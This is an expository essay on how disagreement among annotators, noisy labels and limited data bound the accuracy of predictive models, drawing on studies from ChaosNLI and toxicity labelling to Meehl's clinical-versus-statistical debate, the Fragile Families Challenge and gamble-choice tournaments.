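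But five opinions give only a rough estimate of what a profession thinks. When 80% of radiologists would give the same answer, a panel of five still splits three to two about a quarter of the time. The outside radiologists scored 63%, which suggests that opinion was less divided than the panel's votes, because they would have scored 52% if the profession were split 60–40. If all eight radiologists are interchangeable, a program that always gave the answer more popular in the profession would have scored between 63% and 75% on the split X-rays.

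Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) had already tested the claim directly in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. They took 3,113 pairs of sentences from two datasets, one built from image captions and the other from mixed texts. Five annotators had originally judged whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither, and they had split three to two on every pair. Nie and colleagues collected 100 new labels for each pair and called the result ChaosNLI. For a sample of the pairs, they collected another 100 labels each from different people and scored this second group's majority answer alongside the answers of RoBERTa-large, a strong language model of the time.

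| Answer key | Captions: second crowd | Captions: model | Mixed texts: second crowd | Mixed texts: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Majority of the original five** | 78% | 75% | 66% | 67% |
| **Majority of the first hundred** | 94% | 79% | 86% | 64% |

The model and the crowd of 100 people both score above 60% against the old labels, so a three-to-two split among annotators doesn't limit every classifier to 60% accuracy. The model also looks as good as the crowd against those labels. When the same model is scored on the same questions against the new, better labels, it is 15 points behind the crowd on captions and 22 points behind on mixed texts.

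The main failure on split items, then, is that the test can barely tell good from bad. The model was worse than the crowd, but five labels per item were too few to show it. Anyone who tests a model against a small panel's opinions can miss a real difference in this way, whether the opinions are about X-rays, rude comments or psychiatric diagnoses.

Split items can still rank models if there are enough of them. Elangovan and colleagues report that the accuracy of four language models ranged from 50% to 61% on the 1,599 split pairs of mixed texts, and from 69% to 89% on unanimous pairs. The 11-point spread on the split pairs is far more than chance would produce over that many items.

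The accuracy of the models that Nie and colleagues tested fell from around 0.9 on items where the hundred new annotators mostly agreed to around 0.5 on items where they were most divided. More labels don't help when opinion is evenly divided, because the majority answer then depends on who happened to take part, and failing to predict it isn't a fault in a model.

### Settled opinions and careless answers

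One objection is that much of this disagreement is carelessness, and that researchers should hire better annotators rather than rethink ground truth. Some items in ChaosNLI support this. In one, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the annotators had to judge whether it follows that she is listening to music. Three of the original five said it does, but 93 of the hundred new annotators chose "neither", since she may have nothing playing. In another item, however, the hundred split 50–50 between "follows" and "neither". The first sentence describes a person gliding under a huge parachute at sunrise, and the second describes the person as falling to safety.

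The new annotators had also passed a strict screening. About 40% of applicants failed an opening test of five easy questions. Those who passed it continued to get questions with known answers, and lost the work if their accuracy on these fell below 75%. The annotators who met these standards still disagreed considerably.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, devised a statistical test for the same problem. They asked 50 people to judge each of 500 sentence pairs with a slider, from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". If everyone had the same answer in mind and differed only by small errors, the ratings should form a single bell curve around that answer. They held out ten ratings per pair, fitted the rest with one curve and then with a mixture of several, and checked which fitted the held-out ratings better. For most pairs, the choice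 made no difference. For the others, the mixture nearly always fitted better, so the separate clusters of opinion appeared again among the ten held-out raters. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, puts the share of pairs with plausible variation at 20% or more.

Both studies show that a crowd's disagreement is reproducible, but they don't show that each person's opinion is, because a crowd would reproduce a 50–50 split just as well if every member tossed a coin.

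Repeated answers from the same people can separate the two possibilities. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, used 1.8 million online comments that annotators had marked as toxic or not. The dataset included about 100,000 repeat labels, where someone had judged the same comment more than once. Suppose a person departs from her usual answer with probability $f$ each time. She contradicts herself when exactly one of her two labels is a slip, so the rate of self-contradiction $r$ gives the rate of slips:

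$$r = 2f(1-f) \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}$$

On comments that split roughly 60–40, people contradicted themselves 29% of the time, so the slip rate $f$ is about 18%. Two different people would disagree about such a comment 48% of the time. If slips caused all of that disagreement, people would contradict themselves just as often. Removing the slips turns a 60–40 split into about 65–35, so most of the disagreement remains. However, some annotators may have remembered their first answer, which would make opinions look more settled than they are.

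Gordon and colleagues then rescored a toxicity model using ROC AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.97 against majority labels, but 0.73 when they compared its decisions with each annotator's usual answer.

An imaginary classifier that always gave the majority answer also scored only 0.73, so the low score doesn't by itself show that the model is bad. No system that gives everyone the same verdict can agree with people who disagree with each other. But the model was less precise than the imaginary classifier. Annotators agreed with 51% of its "toxic" verdicts, compared with 77% for the imaginary classifier. The adjustment makes little difference where people mostly agree, as in deciding which meaning of a word a sentence uses, where the best possible accuracy was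 still 99.7%.

The correction is approximate. On 577 comments that some annotators had judged at least three times, it closed only about a third of the gap between the ordinary ROC AUC and the one calculated from people's most frequent answers.

*The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes a labelling project on phrases such as "started the book", where the reader has to supply the missing activity. Typically only one label was correct, but annotators disagreed because they found it hard to imagine a situation other than the first that came to mind. This was neither a slip nor a legitimate difference of view, and a model trained to reproduce their split would have learned their mistake.

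### Three alternatives to one correct label

Plank proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between labels, as distinct from errors. She avoids "disagreement" because it suggests that only one side can be right. Perspectivism is the broader programme of keeping such differences. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) distinguishes a weak form, in which researchers collect many opinions but still merge them into one label, from a strong form, in which they keep every opinion through training and testing. In one of the paper's examples, 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images, and none agreed with the majority on more than 89% of them.

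A model can **predict the distribution of answers** instead of a single label. For example, Steve says "hi!" and the reply is "hi". Four people rated the reply for sarcasm on a scale from 1 to 6 and gave it 1, 3, 1 and 2. The model's target is 50% on 1, 25% on 2 and 25% on 3, and training pushes its probabilities towards those shares. To score a prediction, researchers can measure how far they would have to move the predicted answers along the scale to match the raters' answers. If the model put everything on 1, a quarter of the answers would have to move one step and another quarter two steps, so the distance is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.75.

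In 2020, ordinary models were bad at predicting how people's answers would split. Nie and colleagues measured the gap between the probability a model gave each answer and the share of people who chose it, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst possible). On mixed texts, a second crowd scored 0.07 and every model scored about 0.31, no better than giving the three answers equal probability. None of the models had been trained to match the crowd, and the most accurate ones weren't reliably the best at it.

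Another alternative is to **model each annotator**. The system receives the item and some information about the person, such as an identity code, age and nationality, or answers to earlier items, and predicts that person's label. Adding up the predictions for a group also gives a distribution. *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* (Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues, 2024) reports that models trained on merged labels have low confidence on disputed items, and that training on the separate labels raises it. Higher confidence doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy, but it suggests that merging the labels had removed information a model could learn.

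Neither method determines what to do with a disputed comment. As Gordon and colleagues point out, a platform must either remove it or leave it up. Even with a perfect forecast that 40% of people will object, someone still has to choose whose view counts.

### How well models predict disagreement

The Learning With Disagreements competition tests the first two methods. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round, in which 15 teams submitted predictions on four datasets. The table shows the error in predicting individual annotators, alongside the error of a baseline that always gives the most common answer.

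| Task | Annotators | Baseline error | Best system's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Irony in online replies, yes or no** | 506 | 31.6% | 28.9% |
| **Sarcasm, rated 1 to 6** | 872 | 23.9% of the scale | 15.6% of the scale |
| **Same question in other words, −5 to 5** | 4 | 36.2% of the scale | 8.0% of the scale |
| **Does one sentence follow from another** | 4 | 34.5% | 12.4% |

Predicting who will find a reply ironic was very hard. Only the winning team did significantly better than the baseline, and by less than three percentage points. The large improvements came on the two datasets where the same four people labelled every item. The best systems on these datasets also used the annotators' written explanations for their labels, which most datasets don't have.

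The overall winner was a large language model. Its developers first trained it on more than 40 other datasets rich in disagreement, then gave it as many of each annotator's earlier answers as would fit in its input. These answers greatly improved its predictions, while age, gender and other demographic details made almost no difference, although one team with a smaller model did find nationality and ethnicity useful. The result is encouraging for modelling individuals, since it means people's judgements have patterns that their demographic group doesn't reveal. But every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition doesn't show how well the systems would predict the answers of new annotators.

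The systems did better against the baseline at predicting distributions. On the sarcasm ratings, the best system's average distance was 0.75, the same as in the "hi" example, while the baseline's was 1.17. For irony, the best system's forecast of the share of people who would say "ironic" was off by about 21 percentage points, and the baseline's by about 26.

Part of that 21-point error comes from the small number of labels, about five per item in the irony dataset. If 70% of people would call a reply ironic, the share in a panel of five will differ from 70% by an average of 17 points through chance alone. Even a perfect forecaster would appear to make errors of that size on such an item, so the noise ceiling here may not be far above the best score.

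### How many raters a test needs

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, tried to work out how many labels would be enough. They fitted statistical distributions to real datasets, including ratings of toxic comments, to generate any number of artificial ratings. They then created two artificial models, one that answered just as the human raters did and one with added errors, and checked whether a standard significance test could identify the better one.

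Five to ten ratings per item were often too few to tell which of two models was better. When the score was the average gap between the model's and the humans' mean ratings, a test set of 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item. Few test sets are that large. For a fixed total number of ratings, having fewer items and more raters per item, up to about 100, often worked better. When the score counted the items on which one model came closer than the other, having more items worked better.

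The figure of 25 depends on how different the two models are, and Homan and colleagues chose that difference. They also treated every rating as anonymous, which ignores the habits of individual raters. Still, the usual three to five labels per item are hard to defend as a sample of public opinion. Four annotators are enough for predicting those same four people, which was the aim in half of the competition's individual tasks, but we can learn little from them about anyone else.

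### Whose answers go into the data

More raters won't help if they are the wrong people or aren't free to disagree. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on labelling from 2020 to 2025 and concluded that "ground truth" is largely a product of how annotators are recruited, instructed and paid, and how their labels are merged. Crowdworkers report that they can lose pay for departing from the expected answer, which gives them a reason to guess what the client wants. Even ChaosNLI, which set out to collect differences of opinion, warned workers that an automatic detector would estimate their accuracy and might disqualify them. The detector checked them only on questions with near-unanimous answers, but they didn't know which those were, so the true disagreement could be larger than the data show.

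Munir and colleagues searched for terms such as "epistemic justice" and "perspectivism" as well as neutral ones, so the papers they reviewed probably lean towards critics of the usual practice. The review is qualitative and doesn't establish how often pressure of this kind changes a label. It does identify a newer risk. People increasingly check labels suggested by a model instead of labelling from scratch, and if they all tend to accept the suggestions, they will agree more often but also share more errors.

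In one study in the review, students and members of the community concerned labelled tweets from vulnerable groups in Chicago, and the community members marked more of them as aggressive. Munir and colleagues describe the students as underestimating aggression, which assumes the community's reading is correct. That assumption is reasonable if the aim is to learn how the tweets come across to people around the writer, but less clearly reasonable if the aim is to learn whether the writer meant a threat. Suppose a platform removes tweets that most annotators call aggressive, and 70% of community members but only 20% of students would call a particular tweet aggressive. The platform would remove the tweet if it used only community members, but would leave it up if it used an equal mix of the two groups, because only 45% would call it aggressive. Even if a model predicted both groups' percentages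 perfectly, the platform would still have to choose which annotators to use.

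## Prediction contests with recorded outcomes: experts, formulas and life events

Anyone can check a prediction of a school grade, a bankruptcy or a birth against the recorded outcome, whereas no later event will settle a disagreement between annotators about whether a tweet is aggressive. Researchers can therefore test whether good predictions need human insight by having an expert and a formula predict the same outcomes for the same people.

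In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 contests of this kind, and the formula won or tied in all of them. Grove and Meehl (1996) explain in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the dispute is about how to combine information, which may include test results, life history and even an interviewer's impressions. A clinician thinks the case over, perhaps with colleagues, while a formula applies a fixed rule. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas won clearly in just under half of the studies, clinicians won clearly in eight, and the rest were close to ties. Under stricter ways of counting,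 the formulas' share of clear wins fell to a third.

### A formula that imitates the expert

These formulas usually come from past cases with known outcomes. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, improved predictions without such cases by fitting a formula to the expert's own judgements. He used data that Meehl had collected on 861 psychiatric patients diagnosed with either psychosis (losing touch with reality) or neurosis (distress without losing touch). Each patient had filled in a long personality questionnaire that yields 11 scores. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists saw only the scores and rated every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

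For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses. Yet 25 of the 29 formulas matched the diagnoses better than the ratings they were fitted to. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the psychologists, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only 86 patients and tested them on the other 775, they were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

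Goldberg's explanation was that people get bored, tired and distracted, so they rate the same set of scores differently on different days, and a formula doesn't. The gain and the loss from replacing a clinician with a formula follow from an equation that he took from earlier work on judgement:

$$\text{clinician's accuracy} = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2} \qquad\quad \text{formula's accuracy} = G R_e$$

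$R_e$ is the correlation between the diagnoses and the best possible weighted sum of the scores (0.46). $R_s$ is the correlation between the clinician's ratings and the formula that imitates them (0.77 on average), and $G$ is the correlation between the two weighted sums (0.68). $C$, which averaged 0.08, reflects any insight that a weighted sum can't express, such as an informative combination of scores. The imitating formula's accuracy is $G \times R_e$, or 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. Multiplying this by $R_s$ to account for the clinician's inconsistency gives 0.24, and the term with $C$ adds about 0.05, which brings the total close to the measured 0.28. So the clinicians noticed something that the formulas missed, but they lost more accuracy through inconsistency than they gained from that insight.

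Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists raised the correlation to 0.35. A formula fitted to that average did no better (0.33), presumably because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency.

### What the expert contributes

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, doubted that such formulas distil an expert's wisdom. He and his colleague Corrigan built formulas with random weights, fixing only whether each variable raised or lowered the prediction. They also put all the variables on a common scale and gave them equal weights. The table shows average correlations with the outcome.

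| Task | Human judges | Formulas imitating them | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Psychosis or neurosis** | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| **Student grades, judges in Illinois** | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| **Student grades, judges in Oregon** | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| **Later ratings by professors** | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

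Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights or better, which is evidence against the idea that the judges had sound principles and merely applied them unevenly. The exact weights matter little because different weighted sums of the same variables tend to be strongly correlated. For example, if $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ have a correlation of 0.80. Weights fitted to a small sample can be worse than equal ones because they partly reflect chance. Dawes thought fitted weights were worth using only with at least 15 to 20 cases per variable.

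People still have to decide what to measure. Dawes describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded several features of each, and then rated the overall severity. The severity ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the doctors' codes did. The doctors could identify the relevant features but could not combine them into a useful prediction. Sometimes a guess at the right variables is enough. Dawes subtracted how often couples argued from how often they made love, and the result had a correlation of 0.40 with their ratings of their own happiness, though neither number was a significant predictor alone.

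This rebuts much of the claim that a model has nothing to learn where people lack insight. To build the formulas, people had to name relevant variables and say whether each was positively or negatively related to the outcome, but no one had to explain how the variables produce it.

### Broken legs and convenient outcomes

Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection to relying on formulas. A formula may correctly give a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Clinicians often know decisive facts like this that no formula includes, but they have to distinguish them from facts that only seem decisive. An expert who overrides the formula too often will do worse than the formula. Dawes recalls a hospital that stopped using Goldberg's best diagnostic formula because it made "obvious errors", although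 nobody he knew of had found a clinician who made fewer.

Critics also objected that researchers had picked convenient outcomes, such as first-year grades, instead of whole careers, which matter more. Dawes replied that the distant future is harder for everyone to predict, and that no one had explained why this would reduce the accuracy of formulas more than that of clinicians. That is a fair answer about which would predict better, but it doesn't show that first-year grades measure what an admissions committee cares about. Two of the four outcomes in the table, a diagnosis and a professor's rating, are judgement labels, which record other people's opinions. In those cases the formula was more accurate at predicting what better-informed people would say.

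The admissions formula had a correlation of about 0.4 with later success, against 0.2 for the committee. A dean who heard this replied that "twice nothing is nothing". The square of a correlation is the share of the variation it accounts for, so the formula accounted for about 16% and the committee for about 4%. Dawes was struck that the dean assumed the other 84% could be predicted at all.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

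The largest attempt to find out used a study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers had interviewed the families at the birth and when the child was 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15, tested the children and visited their homes. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest held before the age-15 data became public. Entrants got 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine, and the age-15 outcomes for half the families. They had to predict the outcomes for the rest.

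There were six outcomes: the child's school grades, the child's "grit" (perseverance), whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it suffered, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. All came from what families reported. A total of 160 teams submitted valid entries, and the organisers scored them with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

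where $y_i$ is the real outcome for family $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction, and $\bar{y}$ is the average in the training data. Predicting the average for everyone scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1.

The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.19 means that the typical error was only 10% smaller than if the team had predicted the average grade for every child. The organisers' benchmark used four variables chosen by an expert: the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, and the outcome itself (or something close to it) at age nine. This benchmark was only slightly worse than the best entries and better than many of the others. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

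These scores look less unusual beside those from the older contests. An $R^2$ of 0.19 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44, the same as Goldberg's best diagnostic formula achieved. Meehl's followers considered such figures a success because they compared them with clinicians' accuracy, whereas Salganik and colleagues considered them a failure because they compared them with perfect prediction. Salganik and colleagues didn't test whether social workers or teachers would have done any better.

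Low scores are also harder to interpret for rare events. Only 6% of families in the training data had been evicted, while 21% had experienced a layoff and 23% had taken part in job training. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* (2025) points out that such differences make the $R^2$ figures hard to compare. Suppose a model correctly sorted families into two equal groups, one with a 2% risk of eviction and the other with a 10% risk. Its $R^2$ would be only 0.03, but a housing charity could make good use of the fivefold difference in risk.

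Poor prediction extends beyond the six outcomes. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, from taking honours courses to selling drugs, training up to 15,160 models for each. Some outcomes were much more predictable than others, but most were not very predictable. Even for the most predictable outcomes, this elaborate procedure was typically little better than an extremely simple one.

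### Three reasons for a bad prediction

Sara McLanahan, a sociologist whose team had collected the data, told Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2020) that either luck plays a major role in life or social scientists are missing important variables. For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose children had much better or worse grades than the best model predicted. The main interviewer knew neither the predictions nor the grades.

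They split the expected error into two parts. Let $X$ be everything the survey recorded about a child, $Y$ the child's grades, and $\hat{f}(X)$ the model's prediction:

$$E\big[(Y-\hat{f}(X))^2\big] = \underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big]}_{\text{irreducible error}} + \underbrace{E\big[(\hat{f}(X)-E[Y \mid X])^2\big]}_{\text{learning error}}$$

Learning error arises when the model hasn't found the average grade of children who gave the same answers. More families would reduce it, but a survey can't recruit enough of them. With 12,942 yes-or-no questions, there would be far more possible sets of answers than people who have ever lived.

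Irreducible error is the spread of grades among children whose answers were identical. The name is slightly misleading, because better questions could reduce some of it. A girl named Lola averaged 3.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, while the model had predicted 3.04. An elderly neighbour used to get her ready for school while her mother was in trouble, and the survey hadn't asked about such neighbours. Hennessey, who averaged 1.25 against a prediction of 2.71, had said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, which didn't distinguish a distant relationship from one with physical fights.

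Other causes didn't exist yet at the time of the survey. Bella's father died after she turned nine, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. Charles got poor grades in the one term that counted because he was attending online school from the basement, where he played video games. Nobody could have known about these broken legs at the time of the prediction, so a clinician would have had no advantage over a formula.

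The interviews are a useful source of possible causes but a poor way to measure them. The people interviewed were explaining their lives in hindsight, and people often do this using everyday theories, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did. Nobody has shown that a question about neighbours would improve predictions for other children. Lundberg and colleagues found no small set of extra questions that they thought would have greatly improved the predictions.

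### Births, national registers and language models

A Dutch contest gives a better idea of how much each cause matters. In *Births are difficult to predict*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) describe how 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the following three years. Some used a survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people. Others used government registers of about 6 million people, with records of income, jobs, housing and family going back to 1995. The organisers scored the predictions with F1, where 1 is perfect.

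The best survey model scored 0.76 and the best register model 0.59. The register model correctly identified 64% of the people who had a child, but 45% of the people it predicted would have a child didn't have one. Both winners used decision trees, a well-established method. A large language model trained on life histories written as text scored 0.57, as did a version of life2vec, a neural network that researchers first trained on Danish registers to predict deaths and other outcomes.

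**The number of people** was not the main limit on these models. The register models improved little after about 100,000 people, although they had 4 million to learn from, and the survey model improved little after about 1,000. Newer methods or richer records might make better use of large samples.

**Missing measurements** mattered more. Register models had no data on what people wanted. A survey model that used only people's stated plans for having children scored 0.64, and the best models did substantially worse without those plans. When Sivak and colleagues tested the winning survey and register models on the same people, the survey model made smaller errors. Human insight helps here because people know their own intentions, and a model can use that knowledge as one more variable.

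**Chance** also explains part of the shortfall from a perfect score. Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which age, partnership and the wish for a child decided who tried to conceive, while luck decided the month of conception, miscarriages and contraceptive failures. A model given all three facts scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on a simulated survey, depending on how many births came from failed contraception. The remaining gap, between 0.76 and those scores, could be due to missing measurements or other kinds of luck, such as meeting someone or losing a job.

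The ceiling is a rough estimate. Nobody in the simulation changes their mind or puts off trying, which makes births too predictable, but genetic or medical data might explain some of what the simulation treats as luck. The study's best models scored three times as high as simple demographic baselines, though some of that gap may come from the threshold for predicting a birth. The baselines predicted one only when its probability was above 50%, while several teams had tuned this threshold to raise their F1, which can make a large difference on its own for an event that happens to 15% of people.

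Language models have done better on other tests. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained one on the life histories of about 65,000 Germans, written as sequences of events such as finishing school, marrying or retiring. The model had to predict the next event in a person's life and the age at which it happened. It got both right in 35.3% of cases, compared with 15.0% for the best conventional method. Most of that advantage was in timing, because it predicted the type of event correctly in 61.6% of cases, compared with 58.2%. The task is easier than the Dutch one in some respects. There is always a next event to predict, and a few events are close to automatic. For example, people who start military service nearly always finish it.

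Language models can also extract measurements from material that older methods couldn't use well. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) reports that models reading childhood essays by members of a British cohort born in 1958 predicted the writers' cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessment. Education tends to follow from abilities that already show in childhood writing, more so than an eviction or a layoff does.

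### Does it matter what kind of task it is?

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who helped organise the Fragile Families Challenge, drew a general lesson from it in a 2019 lecture, *How to Recognize AI Snake Oil*. He divided the uses of AI into three groups. He saw rapid progress in perception, such as recognising faces or transcribing speech. He expected AI to improve at automated judgement, such as detecting spam or hate speech and grading essays, but never to be perfect, because people disagree about the right answer. He called the third, predicting social outcomes such as who will reoffend or do well in a job, "fundamentally dubious", and argued that AI was no better at it than a simple score based on a few facts.

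This ordering counts against the argument that machine learning fails where the truth is unclear. Outside perception, social outcomes have the least disputed labels, since a person was either rearrested or wasn't, yet Narayanan thought AI did worst at predicting them. Even a clear label is hard to predict from inputs that contain little information about it.

His groups are less clear-cut than they seem. He counted diagnosis from medical scans as perception, but the radiologists in Elangovan and colleagues' study often split three to two. Cantrell and colleagues found that predictability also varies widely within the social outcomes, and Lundberg and colleagues expect it to be higher over very short periods or when an outcome's past value is a good guide to its next one. How far ahead a prediction reaches and what the data contain probably matter more than which group the task belongs to.

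Narayanan extended the case with Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor and Solon Barocas in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), which is about systems that decide what happens to people by predicting their futures. The four argue that such systems share several flaws that better engineering won't easily fix. Accuracy is limited and can differ between groups. People change their behaviour to get a better score, and those who are turned down often can't contest the decision. The people being scored may also differ from those in the training data. Even a good prediction doesn't show what to do, because a school can know that a pupil will probably fail without knowing whether a tutor would help.

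Judges and admissions committees also make predictions, with most of the same flaws as models, and the research since Meehl gives little reason to prefer theirs. Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate that replacing judges' bail decisions with a model could cut the number of people jailed before trial by 40% with no increase in crime. A model that predicts poorly can therefore still improve on human judgment. But this supports using a simple formula at least as much as a complex model, and Dawes and Narayanan agree on that.

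The reply is weaker against another of the paper's objections, that the recorded outcome is often a stand-in for what decision-makers care about. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but the records cover arrests, which also depend on where the police patrol. More data would make forecasts of arrests more accurate, but not necessarily forecasts of crime.

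## Choice experiments: predicting decisions that people do not repeat consistently

When people choose between two gambles in an experiment, the recorded choice is exactly what the researcher wants to predict, whereas an arrest is an imperfect record of crime. The choice is still difficult to predict because the same person may pick the other gamble next week.

Suppose someone can have either 20 tokens for certain or a 20% chance of 100 tokens. Both options have the same expected value (the average payoff over many tries) of 20 tokens. Choices like this are a good test of whether a model can learn what people can't explain. Each choice takes seconds, so researchers can collect many of them, and theorists have proposed dozens of rival accounts of how people make them. People can only partly explain these choices themselves, since participants in the study of homes and films by Morris and colleagues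 knew which attributes mattered to them but were much less accurate about how they had combined them.

According to expected utility theory, people attach a personal value to each payoff, weight it by its probability, and choose the option with the larger total. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, lets people distort the probabilities as well:

$$V = \sum_i \pi(p_i)\,v(x_i)$$

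Here $v(x_i)$ is the subjective value of payoff $x_i$, and $\pi(p_i)$ is the weight given to its probability. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) fitted a later version of the theory to the answers of Swiss students. In the fitted curve, a 5% chance had a weight of about 10%, and a 90% chance had a weight of about 61%.

Other theories explain the same quirks differently. Erev, Ert and colleagues (2017), in *From anomalies to forecasts*, point out that many of these explanations imply contradictory tendencies, so a list of quirks doesn't give a clear forecast for a new gamble. They held tournaments to address this problem.

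### BEAST, a model built by hand

In the first tournament, in 2010, teams fitted their models to people's choices on one set of gambles, then predicted the share of people who would take the risky option (the choice rate) on another set. The winning entry was a simple statistical formula based on the payoffs, the probabilities and the difference in expected value. Its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the actual choice rates, compared with 0.86 for prospect theory.

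For the 2015 tournament, Erev and colleagues built a model called BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools). In BEAST, a person prefers option A to option B if

$$[EV_A - EV_B] + [ST_A - ST_B] + e > 0$$

where $EV$ is an option's expected value and $e$ is random error. $ST$ is the average of a few outcomes that the person imagines for that option. There are four ways of imagining an outcome, which Agassi and Plonsky (2024), in *Beyond analytic bounds*, describe in detail.

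| Sampling tool | Rule for imagining an outcome | 20% chance of 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| **Unbiased** | follow the stated probabilities | 100 one time in five |
| **Uniform** | treat all outcomes as equally likely | 100 half the time |
| **Pessimistic** | take the worst outcome | always 0 |
| **Sign** | follow the probabilities, but notice only gain, loss or neither | a gain one time in five |

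The safe option always gives 20 tokens, so someone who happens to imagine winning 100 will tend to gamble, while someone who imagines the worst outcome will take the safe option. Because each sample is small and random, the same person can choose differently on two occasions even if her tastes haven't changed. Unlike prospect theory, BEAST has no curve that distorts payoffs or probabilities, so it describes a very different mental process.

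Which of the two predicts better depends on the test. Agassi and Plonsky re-examined a comparison of 58 models that a version of prospect theory had won. They added BEAST, which had been left out because it runs on simulations and is awkward to fit, and a more flexible version of it. The flexible version came fifth on gambles that mixed gains and losses and tenth on gambles with gains only, but it beat all 58 models on the only two datasets made up entirely of randomly selected gambles. The original BEAST did poorly on gambles that researchers had designed to produce particular effects. When the models were used to predict the choices of people they had not been fitted to, both versions were among the top three on mixed gambles.

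### Networks that learn from a theory before they learn from people

Machine learning did very badly at first. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, list four standard methods that learned only from the raw payoffs and probabilities in the 2015 tournament. With fewer than 100 gambles to learn from, the best of them was typically off by 23 percentage points. (The typical errors in this section are root-mean-square errors, which count large misses more heavily than a plain average does.)

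Bourgin and colleagues made up for the shortage of data by generating about 100,000 artificial gambles and using BEAST to predict the choice rate for each. They trained a neural network to reproduce those predictions, then trained it further, in small steps, on the real choices. The network could start from what BEAST's designers knew and correct it where people behaved differently.

| Model | Typical error, 2015 contest | Typical error, 2018 contest |
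|---|---|---|
| **Best standard method, raw gambles only** | 23 points | not reported |
| **BEAST (updated for 2018)** | 9.9 points | 8.4 points |
| **Contest winner** | 9.4 points | 7.5 points |
| **Network pre-trained on BEAST** | 7.3 points | 6.9 points |

They trained this network after the contests, when the answers were public, and chose its design by trying about 20,000 settings. They warn that researchers who keep returning to a published test set can end up fitting their models to it, and that scores on so few gambles vary a lot by chance.

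So they collected a much larger dataset, choices13k, of online workers' choices on 13,006 problems. A network trained on about 100 of these problems was typically off by 20 points, or by 13 if it had first learned from BEAST. Learning from the theory first made up for a lack of data, but it gave almost no advantage once the networks had all the training data, when both were off by a little under 10 points.

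Part of the remaining error is due to chance, because only 16 people on average answered each problem. If 60% of all workers would take a certain gamble, the share among 16 who choose once each would typically differ from 60% by 12 points. These workers chose five times each, which could reduce the difference to as little as 5.5 points if their choices were independent. An error of just under 10 points may therefore be close to the lowest a model could achieve on evenly divided problems.

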